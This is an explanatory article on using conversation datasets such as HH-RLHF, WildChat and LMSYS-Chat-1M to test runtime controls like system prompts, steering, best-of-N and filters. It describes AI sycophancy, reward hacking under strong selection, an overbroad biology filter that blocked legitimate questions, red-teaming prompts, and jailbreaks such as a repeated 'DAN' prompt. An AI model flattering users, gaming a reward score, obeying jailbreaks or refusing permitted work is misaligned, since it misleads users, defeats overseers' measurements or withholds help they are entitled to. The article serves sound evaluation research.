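# Conversation datasets as testbeds for evaluating alignment and behaviour-control methods

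## What a test of runtime control on recorded conversations involves

A conversation dataset, or corpus, is a stored collection of exchanges between people and AI assistants. Some, such as HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant, contain conversations that paid crowdworkers or volunteers wrote for the dataset. Others, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, are logs of people using a chatbot for their own purposes. Developers use these datasets to train models, and researchers also use them to test runtime control methods, which change how a model behaves during use without changing its weights (the numbers learned in training). Examples include placing an instruction before the conversation and using a classifier to block dangerous requests.

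The tester cuts off a recorded conversation after a user message and has a model write the next reply, once with the control and once without. Whether the difference between the replies is meaningful depends largely on which conversations the tester uses.

### How an assistant produces a reply

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes probabilities for the next one. Chat software therefore has to turn a conversation into a single sequence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual layout. The system prompt comes first and contains instructions that the user neither writes nor normally sees. The user's and the assistant's messages then alternate, each between markers that give the speaker's role. The sequence ends with a marker that opens a new assistant message, and the model adds one token at a time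 until it produces the marker that closes the message. When the user writes again, the software repeats the process with the longer sequence.

A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply to it, though some papers count each message as a turn. A prefix is the start of a recorded conversation, up to and including a user message, that a model has to continue. The two possible prefixes of a two-turn conversation are therefore the first user message alone and everything up to and including the second.

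The model's only record of the conversation is the text sequence it is given, so researchers can fill the assistant's turns with another model's replies and the model under test will continue as if they were its own. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used this method to study sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Researchers took real conversations in which older Claude models had been sycophantic, gave part of each to two newer models as history, and graded what the newer models wrote next.

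Recorded conversations can also serve as training material. Lambert explains that developers usually exclude the user's messages from what the model learns to predict, so the model learns to write answers rather than questions, and that a conversation of several turns can yield one training example per reply. A simpler use, in testing, takes one user message, usually the first, as a standalone prompt and discards the rest. Other tests keep the conversation history. WildBench, the benchmark used in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), consists of 1,024 conversations held out from WildChat; the model receives everything before the last reply and has to write that reply. A long conversation can supply several such tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cut its transcripts, most of them from WildChat, at every assistant message,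 which gave 2,061 prompts for one of the two models it studied.

### Four families of runtime control

A runtime control leaves the original model intact, so researchers can compare the same model with and without the control. Developers can also adjust a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which changes its weights through further training on chosen examples. The effect of fine-tuning is hard to isolate when other things change too. For example, Anthropic measured less sycophancy in its newer models, but could not say how much of the drop came from the new training data.

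The most familiar control is the system prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, every conversation in the Claude apps starts with one, which supplies current information and encourages certain behaviours. Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the published prompts for two releases and found new instructions to keep answers brief and avoid the word "genuinely". Updates to these prompts do not apply to Anthropic's API, so a researcher who tests a Claude model through the API is testing it without the instructions that app users get.

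Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers each layer computes for every token. A common method is to compute the difference between the average activations from replies that show a behaviour and from replies that do not. Adding this difference vector to the activations during generation strengthens the behaviour, subtracting it weakens the behaviour, and a multiplier sets the size of the change. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, added a vector of this kind at every token position in a middle layer. They also tried activation capping, which intervenes only when the activations leave their normal range. Steering requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers mostly study it on models with public weights.

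Reward-guided decoding relies on a second model, called a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of replies and gives any new reply a numerical score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) distinguishes between using the score to choose the best of several complete replies and using it to shift the probabilities of the next token during generation. The simplest way to choose among complete replies is best-of-N, in which the model writes N replies and the user sees the one with the highest score. Best-of-N can only pick from what the model is able to write. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) tries to overcome this limit by inserting a few tokens that push generation towards higher scores.

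A filter is a classifier that checks inputs, outputs or both, and blocks or flags what it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one in use. When the classifier flags a biology request, the system passes it to a less capable model, Opus 5. The classifier can flag harmless material by mistake or miss harmful material. According to Anthropic's support pages, the current Fable models run such checks on every user request, and the system blocks some requests without passing them to a substitute.

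### One conversation, start to finish

In an invented conversation, a woman writes that her brother has cancelled dinner at the last minute twice this month, and asks whether she should stop inviting him. The assistant suggests that she first ask him what is going on. She replies that she already knows he doesn't care about her, and that anyone could see it. In the recorded reply, the assistant gives way and agrees that her brother clearly does not value her.

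A tester who wants to reduce sycophancy would pick the longer prefix, which ends with her second message, because that message puts pressure on the model. In Anthropic's data, 18% of guidance conversations in which users pushed back contained sycophantic behaviour, compared with 9% of those without pushback. The tester discards the recorded final reply, which is a poor baseline because it may have come from an older model with an unknown system prompt. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) compared new replies with the original ChatGPT replies in WildChat, which is a reasonable way to test whether a newly trained model beats an old one. To measure the effect of a control, however, the tester needs fresh replies from the same model with the control switched off.

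The tester then applies each control to the same model and the same prefix. For the system prompt, the tester adds an instruction not to judge absent people from one side's account. For steering, the tester computes a direction from pairs of replies, one that gives in to the user and one that does not, and subtracts it. For best-of-N, the model writes sixteen replies and a reward model picks one. Filters are less suited to this test because developers mostly build them for dangerous content, but a classifier could check each draft for one-sided verdicts and replace any it flags with a second model's answer. Because generation involves chance, the tester collects perhaps ten final replies under each condition, which takes 160 generations for best-of-sixteen.

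In most current work, a language model, called an LLM judge, then scores the replies against written criteria. Anthropic's criteria for sycophancy included whether Claude was willing to push back, whether it kept its position when challenged, and whether its praise matched the merit of the idea. The judge should see the conversation and the reply, but nothing that reveals which control produced the reply.

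Suppose the judge marks six of the ten uncontrolled replies as sycophantic, three of ten under the system prompt and two of ten under steering. Steering produces the fewest sycophantic replies, but a second round of grading shows that four of the steered replies barely address the user's question. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a measure that accounts for this problem. A judge rates each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it shows the target behaviour, whether it answers the instruction and whether it is fluent. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or zero if any of them is zero.

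The tester would also run the controls on requests where they should make no difference, such as a question about how long to boil an egg. The tester has to repeat all of this on hundreds or thousands of other prefixes, because results from one conversation can't support a general claim.

### Five demands on the data

The conversations should resemble the use one cares about. If the control is meant for people asking about their families, its effect on homework questions is weak evidence. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had access to ChatGPT traffic, so they could measure the effect of a mismatch in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They regenerated replies to recorded conversation prefixes to forecast how often new models would misbehave after release. Forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, and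 forecasts from a version of WildChat with conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.44. The WildChat forecasts were still informative, so a mismatch of this size weakens a test without making it worthless. Logs of real use may also include much besides ordinary chat. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found many near-identical automated requests for jobs such as translation in the later part of a larger WildChat release, and excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from its main analysis.

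The target behaviour also has to occur often enough for a control to change it. About 6% of the Claude conversations in Anthropic's sample asked for personal guidance, and 9% of those contained sycophancy. A random thousand conversations would thus hold about five such cases, too few to tell a good control from a useless one. Rarer failures can be missing from a sample entirely. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Testers can find more failures by selecting conversations in which models have already failed, as Anthropic did for its test, but the sample then no longer resembles ordinary use, and the failure rates show how the model behaves under pressure. A tester usually has to trade off the number of failures against resemblance to ordinary use, or run both kinds of sample and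 keep the results separate.

The test must also include harmless requests, because a control that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a corpus of only dangerous questions. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, knowing that it would frustrate legitimate users, and later retrained the filter, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. A test containing only questions about weapons would have shown little of that improvement. Steering has less predictable side effects, which a test would miss if it measured only the target behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behaviour shifted others, across 67 behaviours and three models, and found that such shifts were widespread and often asymmetric. Strengthening one behaviour may amplify a second, for example, while strengthening the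 second suppresses the first. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two small models and found that no steering method produced more of the target behaviour than a well-made prompt without doing more damage elsewhere.

An independent scorer matters most for reward-guided decoding. If the reward model that picks the reply also grades it, best-of-sixteen is bound to look good. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the danger as a selection score that keeps rising while true quality falls, once selection passes a certain strength. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows this pattern for best-of-N, where quality improves and then declines as N grows. Other controls can have the same problem. A filter graded by its own classifier will appear to miss nothing, and a system prompt copied from the judge's criteria may raise the judge's scores without improving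 the replies.

An LLM judge from outside the method also has biases. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) lists the known ones, including preferences for longer replies, replies shown earlier and the judge's own writing. Self-preference may be weaker than researchers thought. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about which reply was better. The preference for length is a more practical concern here, because a control that makes replies longer can score higher for that alone.

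Finally, the data must be able to separate two methods that are close. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) works through a case with 164 questions and a model that gets half of them right. The standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), or about 4 percentage points. Comparing two such models on separate samples multiplies this by √2, and the usual 5% significance threshold multiplies it by 1.96, so two models must differ by about 11 points before the gap counts as significant. Using the same prefixes for both methods helps. If A and B are the two methods' scores on a prefix, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the difference as

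Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

When the same conversations are hard for both methods, the covariance is positive and the noise shrinks. Averaging over several replies per prefix, like the ten in the example, reduces it further. Detecting a change in rare failures still takes many prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that an unpaired test needs about 3,679 prompts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. None of the eight published safety test sets it examined reaches that 80%.

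A dataset that is excellent for training can still fail these demands. Training data is valuable mostly for its replies, which the model learns to produce. Lambert recalls that soon after ChatGPT appeared, as few as 10,000 carefully written human examples were enough for state-of-the-art results. A test of runtime control has the model replace a recorded reply, so the care that went into writing that reply is lost. Curators of training data also tend to remove conversations that went badly, which include many of the situations a control is supposed to fix. If developers have trained a reward model on the same corpus, its training data included the preferred answers to the test prompts, and a control that uses that reward model has an advantage in the test that it will not have with new users.

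## Conversations written by crowdworkers and volunteers

Anthropic collected HH-RLHF before ChatGPT existed, when there were few real conversations with AI assistants to record, so it paid people to have them. A year later, OpenAssistant relied on volunteers. Both organisers decided what contributors should try to do and how they should judge the replies, which shaped the data.

### HH-RLHF: picking one of two replies

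The name HH-RLHF stands for "helpful and harmless" and for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for replies people prefer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic made the dataset. A worker typed a message and saw two replies, usually from a model with 52 billion parameters. The worker picked one and continued the conversation from it, choosing between two new replies at each turn.

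Workers followed two sets of instructions. For the helpfulness task, they asked the model for help with any text-only task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the red-teaming task, they tried to make the model misbehave and picked the more harmful reply. For these pairs, the public release marks the less harmful reply as "chosen".

Helpfulness conversations therefore tend to improve as they go on, while red-teaming conversations get worse. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reprints a red-teaming conversation in which the assistant has already suggested ways to break into a neighbour's house. The user asks whether to go late at night, and both candidate replies continue to give advice. A prefix like this tests whether a control can stop a model from helping further after it has apparently complied, rather than whether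 the model refuses a first request.

Anthropic mostly let its workers decide what counted as "helpful" and "harmful", but it sent its regular workers ideas to try, such as asking the model whether it has a family or pretending that the model had explained bank robbery the day before. Messages like these in the dataset may reflect Anthropic's suggestions more than the behaviour of ordinary users.

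The replies came from three generations of models, and nearly all the red-teaming data comes from the first, which was the weakest. The first batch, from an early model, contains 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. For the second, Anthropic used best-of-N sampling, usually with N = 16, and collected 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 red-teaming comparisons. The third has 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-teaming ones, and its replies came from models that Anthropic had trained on the earlier feedback.

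Papers report different sizes for the dataset because they count different things. The files hold about 161,000 training rows and 8,550 test rows, or roughly 170,000 pairs of texts. One text in each pair has the chosen reply and the other has the rejected reply. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) analysed both columns, for a total of 338,704 texts. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the same figure as the dataset's number of conversations.

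The number of separate conversations is probably closer to 40,000, since Bai and colleagues say a typical conversation contains about four comparisons. That would also fit the average of 2.3 turns that Zheng and colleagues list, because cutting a four-turn conversation at every choice gives texts of one, two, three and four turns, which average 2.5. Rows from the same conversation are not independent, so a tester who treats them as separate cases will overstate the precision of the result.

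The figure of 143 users in the same list appears to be the number of people who answered a survey. Anthropic sent its workers a demographic questionnaire, and 115 general and 28 regular workers replied. About four in five described themselves as white. When Anthropic chose its regular workers, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. If that share held for the whole release, each of them made nearly 7,000 choices on average, and a thousand prompts drawn at random would mostly reflect the habits and interests of those 20 or so people.

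The range of subjects is also narrow in some respects. Obi and colleagues labelled 6,501 of the texts by the main value each expressed. Information seeking accounted for 37% and knowledge for 31%, while justice and human or animal rights accounted for 3%. A tester interested in advice on moral questions would have to search for suitable prompts.

### OpenAssistant: volunteers on both sides

In OpenAssistant, people wrote nearly all the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers took part. The website split the work into small tasks. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, and others checked it for spam and rated it. A lottery then picked which prompts to continue, because far more people wanted to write prompts than answers. Several volunteers could answer the same prompt,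 while others rated and ranked the answers or wrote the user's follow-up messages.

The result is a conversation tree with the opening prompt as its root. Each message can have several replies, and any path down from the root reads as one conversation. Volunteers rated messages on a five-point scale for qualities such as helpfulness, creativity and rudeness, and ticked separate labels for problems such as hate speech. The organisers merged the volunteers' rankings of competing answers into a single order.

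The full dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 ratings. Zheng and colleagues list its 66,497 trees as conversations, but 52,159 of these are a single prompt still in the lottery. Only 10,968 trees are complete, which is the source of the "over 10,000" figure in other descriptions. The complete trees hold 92,365 messages, or about eight each, and counting every path through them would give a different total. All the trees can be used for tests that need only opening prompts, but tests that need conversation history must rely mainly on the complete ones.

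The branching lets a tester keep the opening prompt fixed and vary the assistant's reply, for example to see whether a steering method works equally well after a good answer and a poor one. But because volunteers took on one task at a time, different people could write the first and second user messages in the same conversation. The "user" may therefore have no consistent aim, which makes these conversations a weak basis for studying how a person's needs develop.

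The contributors were not typical users either. The project's guidelines told them to write varied and challenging prompts, and the project rewarded activity with points and leaderboards. A small number of very active people wrote a large share of the messages. Most messages are in English or Spanish. Of the 270 contributors who answered a survey, most were men.

### Recording who is speaking

Anthropic's demographic survey was anonymous and separate from the conversations, so nobody can use it to check whether older and younger workers preferred different replies. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) designed *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* to answer questions like this. They paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to complete a survey and then talk to AI models. In the survey, participants gave their background, rated how much qualities such as factuality mattered to them, and described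 in their own words how an AI should behave.

Each participant was asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software stored the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. The model with the highest score then wrote two candidate replies at every later turn. The dataset has 8,011 conversations, averaging 3.4 turns each.

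A tester could give a model one participant's description of ideal behaviour, unedited, as a system prompt and check whether its replies become more like those the participant rated highly. The effect may be small, because the qualities participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the ones they credited when judging replies.

PRISM's participants all spoke English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. Kirk and colleagues told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, so that length would not sway the ratings. Testers who compare new replies with the recorded ones need to impose the same limit. Despite these limits, *PRISM-X* (2026) used the dataset for experiments on personalised models because few others contain the information such experiments need.

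Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, argue that recruiting varied people achieves little if the replies they choose between are alike. The team, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared the respondents' preferences with the replies of 21 models. In English, the models' replies matched only 41% of the preferences, because nearly all the replies leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. When a model produced four replies independently, only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" in one go raised this to 60%.

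The team then used this method to build Community Alignment, a separate dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of the comparisons. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about the same replies.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) introduces HUMAINE, for which 23,404 paid participants from 22 demographic groups in Britain and the United States evaluated 28 models. Its organisers add new models as they appear, which reduces the problem of outdated replies. In *Talk2AI* (2026), 770 people took part in four rounds of conversation in Italian and reported after each round whether they had changed their minds. It is better suited than the older datasets to testing controls against manipulation.

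### Checking the HH-RLHF labels

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on 63% of about 320 pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Outside researchers have since examined the labels in three ways.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read 4,200 of the replies marked as less harmful, a random tenth of the total. They counted a reply as acceptable if the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Only 11.8% of the replies were acceptable, while 43.7% were harmful. The other 44.5% were harmless because the assistant had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense.

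Given these figures, a tester can't use the "chosen" reply as an example of safe behaviour. The workers may still have chosen well, since a worker who saw two harmful replies could only indicate which was worse, and the early model seldom produced a good refusal. The audit's authors did the labelling themselves and read each conversation only once, so the audit doesn't measure how much two readers would agree.

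Yeh and colleagues had three members of their laboratory relabel 160 pairs, half from each part of the dataset. The three could also answer that both replies were good or both were bad. By majority vote, they preferred the originally rejected reply in 25% of the pairs and judged both replies bad in another 25%. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.46.

Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

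κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is the proportion of annotator pairs that gave an item the same label, averaged over all items. With three annotators, an item scores 1 if all agree, 1/3 if only two agree and 0 if all differ. Pₑ is the agreement expected if annotators assigned labels at random in the proportions in which the labels occur overall, and it equals the sum of the squared proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance.

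Raw agreement percentages are not comparable between tasks with different numbers of options. If the laboratory members had used the four labels equally often, Pₑ would be 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, and a kappa of 0.46 would mean that two annotators agreed about 60% of the time. Anthropic's 63% agreement came from a comparison with only two options, and if both were equally common, it would correspond to a kappa of just 0.26.

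The 0.46 measures agreement among the new annotators, not their agreement with the original workers. It also can't show who was right, since three people can make the same mistake. Yeh and colleagues examined the pairs their annotators disagreed on and attributed only 2% to plain labelling errors. Most of the rest involved subjective questions, different ideas of what makes a reply good, or different thresholds for calling it bad. More careful annotation would not remove these disagreements.

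Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, used GPT-4o to select mathematics questions from HH-RLHF. They drew 50 examples and found that over 40% of the preferred answers were wrong. This figure is weak evidence about other factual questions, and with 50 examples its margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. In one case the worker preferred 3.16 to 3 as the square root of 9. In another, both candidate answers to a simple equation were wrong.

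### Whether a label records a preference

All these checks assume that workers had a preference but may have reported it badly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Position*. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that they often form a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that much preference data contains both kinds of answer, especially on questions of value.

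They tested whether one person gives the same answer twice. HH-RLHF has too few repeated items for this, so they used PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one participant had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of these cases. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, one annotator scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

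The first example is less worrying than the PluriHarms results, because people don't need a stable opinion about a greeting. In PluriHarms, less consistent annotators rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Averaging can't correct this, because the inconsistency pushed the ratings in one direction. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

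Averaging works well against random errors. If each label identified the better reply 63% of the time and the mistakes were independent, the majority of 101 labels for the same pair would be right more than 99% of the time. HH-RLHF has only one label for most pairs, but a reward model trained on all of them can learn what they have in common. Bai and colleagues saw signs of this in their largest reward model, which agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the workers did, although it had learned from the workers. It also picked the better reply in 86% of a separate set of test cases, compared with an average of 75% for people.

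Pooling labels can't remove a mistake that many workers share. For example, workers often preferred replies with broken web links, and more labels of that kind would only reinforce the error. In the three test cases where the reward model was most confidently wrong, it favoured a polished but misleading answer over an honest admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues suggest that these errors also arose because the reward model had learned only from model-generated replies, whereas researchers had written the worst of the misleading answers.

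Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences, and they have not shown that filtering out inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model. The case for using large numbers of noisy labels is therefore reasonably strong for ordinary helpfulness, but weaker for honesty, harm and contested values, which runtime controls usually target.

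### Using these conversations to test a control

A tester who takes only the prompts and grades new replies independently can ignore the flaws in the labels. The flaws matter for reward-guided decoding, where the reward model may have learned from the labels, and for any test that uses the recorded replies as a standard.

HH-RLHF has enough labels to train two reward models, so that one can be used to check the other. Bai and colleagues trained one on each half of the data, then trained an assistant against the first and scored it with the second. At first the two scores rose together, but later the first model gave higher scores than the second. A tester can check best-of-N the same way, using one reward model to pick the reply and the other to grade it. But the same workers labelled both halves, so a habit they share, such as overlooking broken web links, will still raise both scores.

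The separate tasks help with testing filters, which requires both dangerous and harmless requests. But Chehbouni and colleagues found that some red-teaming prompts were innocent, including a question about what to write in alphabet soup. They also found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-teaming part. A filter that reacted to those words could score well on this dataset while blocking harmless questions from religious users. The tester should relabel the prompts and include harmless ones that mention the same groups.

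Testing for sycophancy requires conversations in which users make claims. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) selected 18,064 such examples from HH-RLHF and 10,964 from Community Alignment, with about two claims in each example. The datasets differed in how sound the claims were and how open the users seemed to other views. These differences alone could make a control appear more effective on one dataset than on another.

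PRISM is split equally between open, personal and controversial conversations, so testers can find enough sensitive material without a long search. They can't use the split to estimate how often such subjects come up in ordinary use, because Kirk and colleagues fixed the proportions in advance.

Crowdworkers also write differently from people who use a chatbot for their own reasons. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to tell which of seven datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages with obvious clues such as privacy markers removed. It correctly identified 86% of the HH-RLHF conversations, the highest rate for any of the seven datasets, compared with 14% expected from guessing.

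Choosing HH-RLHF prompts to match the topics of real traffic is unlikely to remove the difference, so a tester could still have messages that real users would seldom write. When Suh and Chang matched pairs of other datasets by topic, task, type of follow-up and length, the classifier's accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

One likely reason is that a paid worker has nothing at stake. Someone who invents a quarrel with a brother doesn't have to decide whether to phone him, and has little reason to push back on unwelcome advice. Messages in HH-RLHF also average only about 19 tokens, compared with about 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The model the workers wrote to could not look anything up, so the dataset contains little of the research and longer practical work that people now give to assistants.

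## Conversations recorded from real users

LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat and ShareGPT are the best-known public logs of real chatbot use. None is a random sample of chatbot users, because each collection method attracted particular people and encouraged particular requests.

### Three ways of collecting a log

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations that Zheng and colleagues collected from April to August 2023 on a free website they ran, where anyone could chat with 25 language models without registering. Visitors could talk to one model or put the same question to two, which they either chose themselves or were given at random with the names hidden. The team regularly published rankings of the models to keep people interested. The conversations came from 210,479 IP addresses, and visitors accepted terms of use that allowed publication.

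A site for comparing models attracts people who want to test models, so many messages are tests rather than requests for help. Nearly half the conversations (490,712) are with Vicuna-13B, an early open model and one of the site's defaults. GPT-4 accounts for 7,304 and Claude 2 for 2,241. Most of the recorded replies are therefore weak even by the standards of 2023. Zheng and colleagues still consider the prompts valuable even without the replies.

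The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, collected WildChat by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for consent to publish their chats. The first release covers April 2023 to May 2024. The institute put its chatbots on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and warns that users came mainly from the IT sector. Users didn't need an account, which may have encouraged conversations they would avoid on a site that required registration. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) suggest that people also used the chatbots because they could request forbidden material without risking a ban from OpenAI.

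WildChat's chatbots used OpenAI's models through its API, so the recorded replies may differ from those ChatGPT would have given. For example, GPT-4 sometimes identified itself as GPT-3 in WildChat but gave its version correctly in the ChatGPT app. The institute suspects that the app's system prompt caused the difference.

ShareGPT consists of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share online. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it contains 94,145 conversations, with an average of 3.5 turns. People are more likely to share an impressive or useful answer than a dull one, and they can leave out anything embarrassing. Mireshghallah and colleagues compared samples and found far more explanation, information retrieval and code generation in ShareGPT than in WildChat, a difference they attribute to users choosing what to share.

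LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat are about the same size, but WildChat's messages are longer and OpenAI's moderation classifier flags more of them as toxic:

| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat, first release |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,039,785 |
| Average turns per conversation | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Average tokens per user message | 70 | 296 |
| Languages | 154 or 65 | 68 |
| User messages flagged as toxic | 3.08% | 6.05% |
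| Assistant messages flagged as toxic | 4.12% | 5.18% |

Zheng and colleagues report more than 150 automatically detected languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Yan and colleagues list 65. For OpenAssistant, Yan and colleagues count 46,283 conversations in 11 languages, both much lower than the figures Zheng and colleagues give. Language detectors often make mistakes on short messages, so some of the rarer languages reported may not be in the data. A tester who needs prompts in a particular language should check how many usable ones the dataset contains.

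### What people asked for

Users asked for help with writing or other creative work in 61.9% of a sample of WildChat conversations. Coding is more prominent in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zheng and colleagues grouped the user messages from 100,000 of its English conversations into 20 clusters by similarity and had GPT-4 summarise the typical messages in each. Five clusters were about coding and software, and three were about unsafe topics.

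A few heavy users can change such figures considerably. When Mireshghallah and colleagues sampled WildChat conversations at random, story writing was the most common task. When they took only one conversation per IP address and removed near-duplicates, explanation was the most common, and story writing ranked below information retrieval, coding and editing. A random sample is suitable for estimating how a control would affect the service's total traffic, while a sample with one conversation per address is more informative about its effect on the typical user.

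Most conversations are short. Only about 41% of WildChat's have more than one turn, so tests that need some history can't use more than half the dataset. Far fewer conversations would be long enough to test whether steering wears off after ten turns.

Many prompts are copies. Zheng and colleagues found two clusters with many messages built on the same template, which scripts may have submitted in batches. Users also share jailbreaks, prompts meant to get past a model's safety training. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M for typical jailbreak phrases. They found 6,403 messages but only 2,199 distinct texts, and one version of the "DAN" prompt appeared 191 times. A filter that recognised that version would score 191 successes for stopping one attack. Testers should remove copies,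 or at least count each text once, before calculating a success rate.

### Toxicity labels depend on the detector

WildChat's creators checked its messages with two classifiers. Detoxify, which is open source, flagged 8.12% of user messages, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 6.05%. The two agreed on only 3.73%. The share of messages that at least one of them flagged is

8.12 + 6.05 − 3.73 = 10.44%.

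About 4%, 6%, 8% or 10% of the same messages count as toxic, depending on the rule. The 8.12% figure includes every message that Detoxify scored above 0.1, and a higher threshold would flag fewer.

These differences can decide the result of a filter test. Suppose a filter behaves exactly like Detoxify. If the tester treats OpenAI's labels as the truth, the filter will appear to miss 38% of the toxic messages (2.32 out of 6.05) and to raise false alarms on another 4.39% of all messages. If the tester uses Detoxify's labels instead, the same filter will appear to make no errors.

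Labels can also change when a company updates its classifier. Zheng and colleagues selected 110 difficult messages, most of them toxic, that one version of OpenAI's service had failed to flag. They gave the messages to the next version and to GPT-4, and compared the answers with their own labels. The new version had an F1 score of 0.36 and GPT-4 had 0.71, on a scale where misses and false alarms both lower the score and a perfect classifier gets 1. Because the messages were chosen from those the earlier version hadn't flagged, the scores are weak evidence of performance on ordinary traffic, but they show that an unflagged message can still be harmful.

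Most of the flagged material is sexual. Sexual content makes up 88.5% of flagged user messages in WildChat and appears in 33,968 of the 54,427 flagged conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Only 863 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are flagged for self-harm. A filter's overall score on either dataset will therefore mostly reflect how it treats sexual content. Developers concerned with self-harm or weapons should report those categories separately, and will probably need prompts from other sources.

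A toxicity classifier doesn't distinguish attacks on the assistant from requests for offensive content. Zeng and colleagues compared OpenAI's harassment and hate flags with a list of phrases that users direct at a chatbot, such as insults, threats and orders to ignore its instructions. Of the 16,484 user messages with such flags, about a fifth also matched the list. An LLM judge classified 8.1% of a set of 223 flagged messages without a match as aimed at the assistant. Most of the others were requests for toxic content, such as racist jokes. After correcting for false matches, Zeng and colleagues estimate that users mistreat the assistant in 0.90% of their messages. The true rate may be higher, because a small check of unflagged messages found 4 missed cases among 29.

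### Provocation in the first message

In LMSYS-Chat-1M, provocative content is most common at the start of a conversation. Zeng and colleagues report harassment flags on 1.44% of first messages and 0.50% of second messages. Jailbreaks and aggressive demands fall similarly, from 1.14% to 0.53%. Insults and threats are an exception, rising from 0.84% of first messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages. They also rise among conversations that reach twelve turns, so the increase isn't only due to calmer users leaving early.

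These patterns suggest that many visitors arrived with a prepared attack, while others became annoyed during the conversation. A test that uses only opening messages will contain many prepared attacks but little of the frustration that builds up later. It suits testing a jailbreak filter. It is less suitable for checking whether a system prompt keeps an assistant steady when the user gets angry, which requires later messages and the history that led to them.

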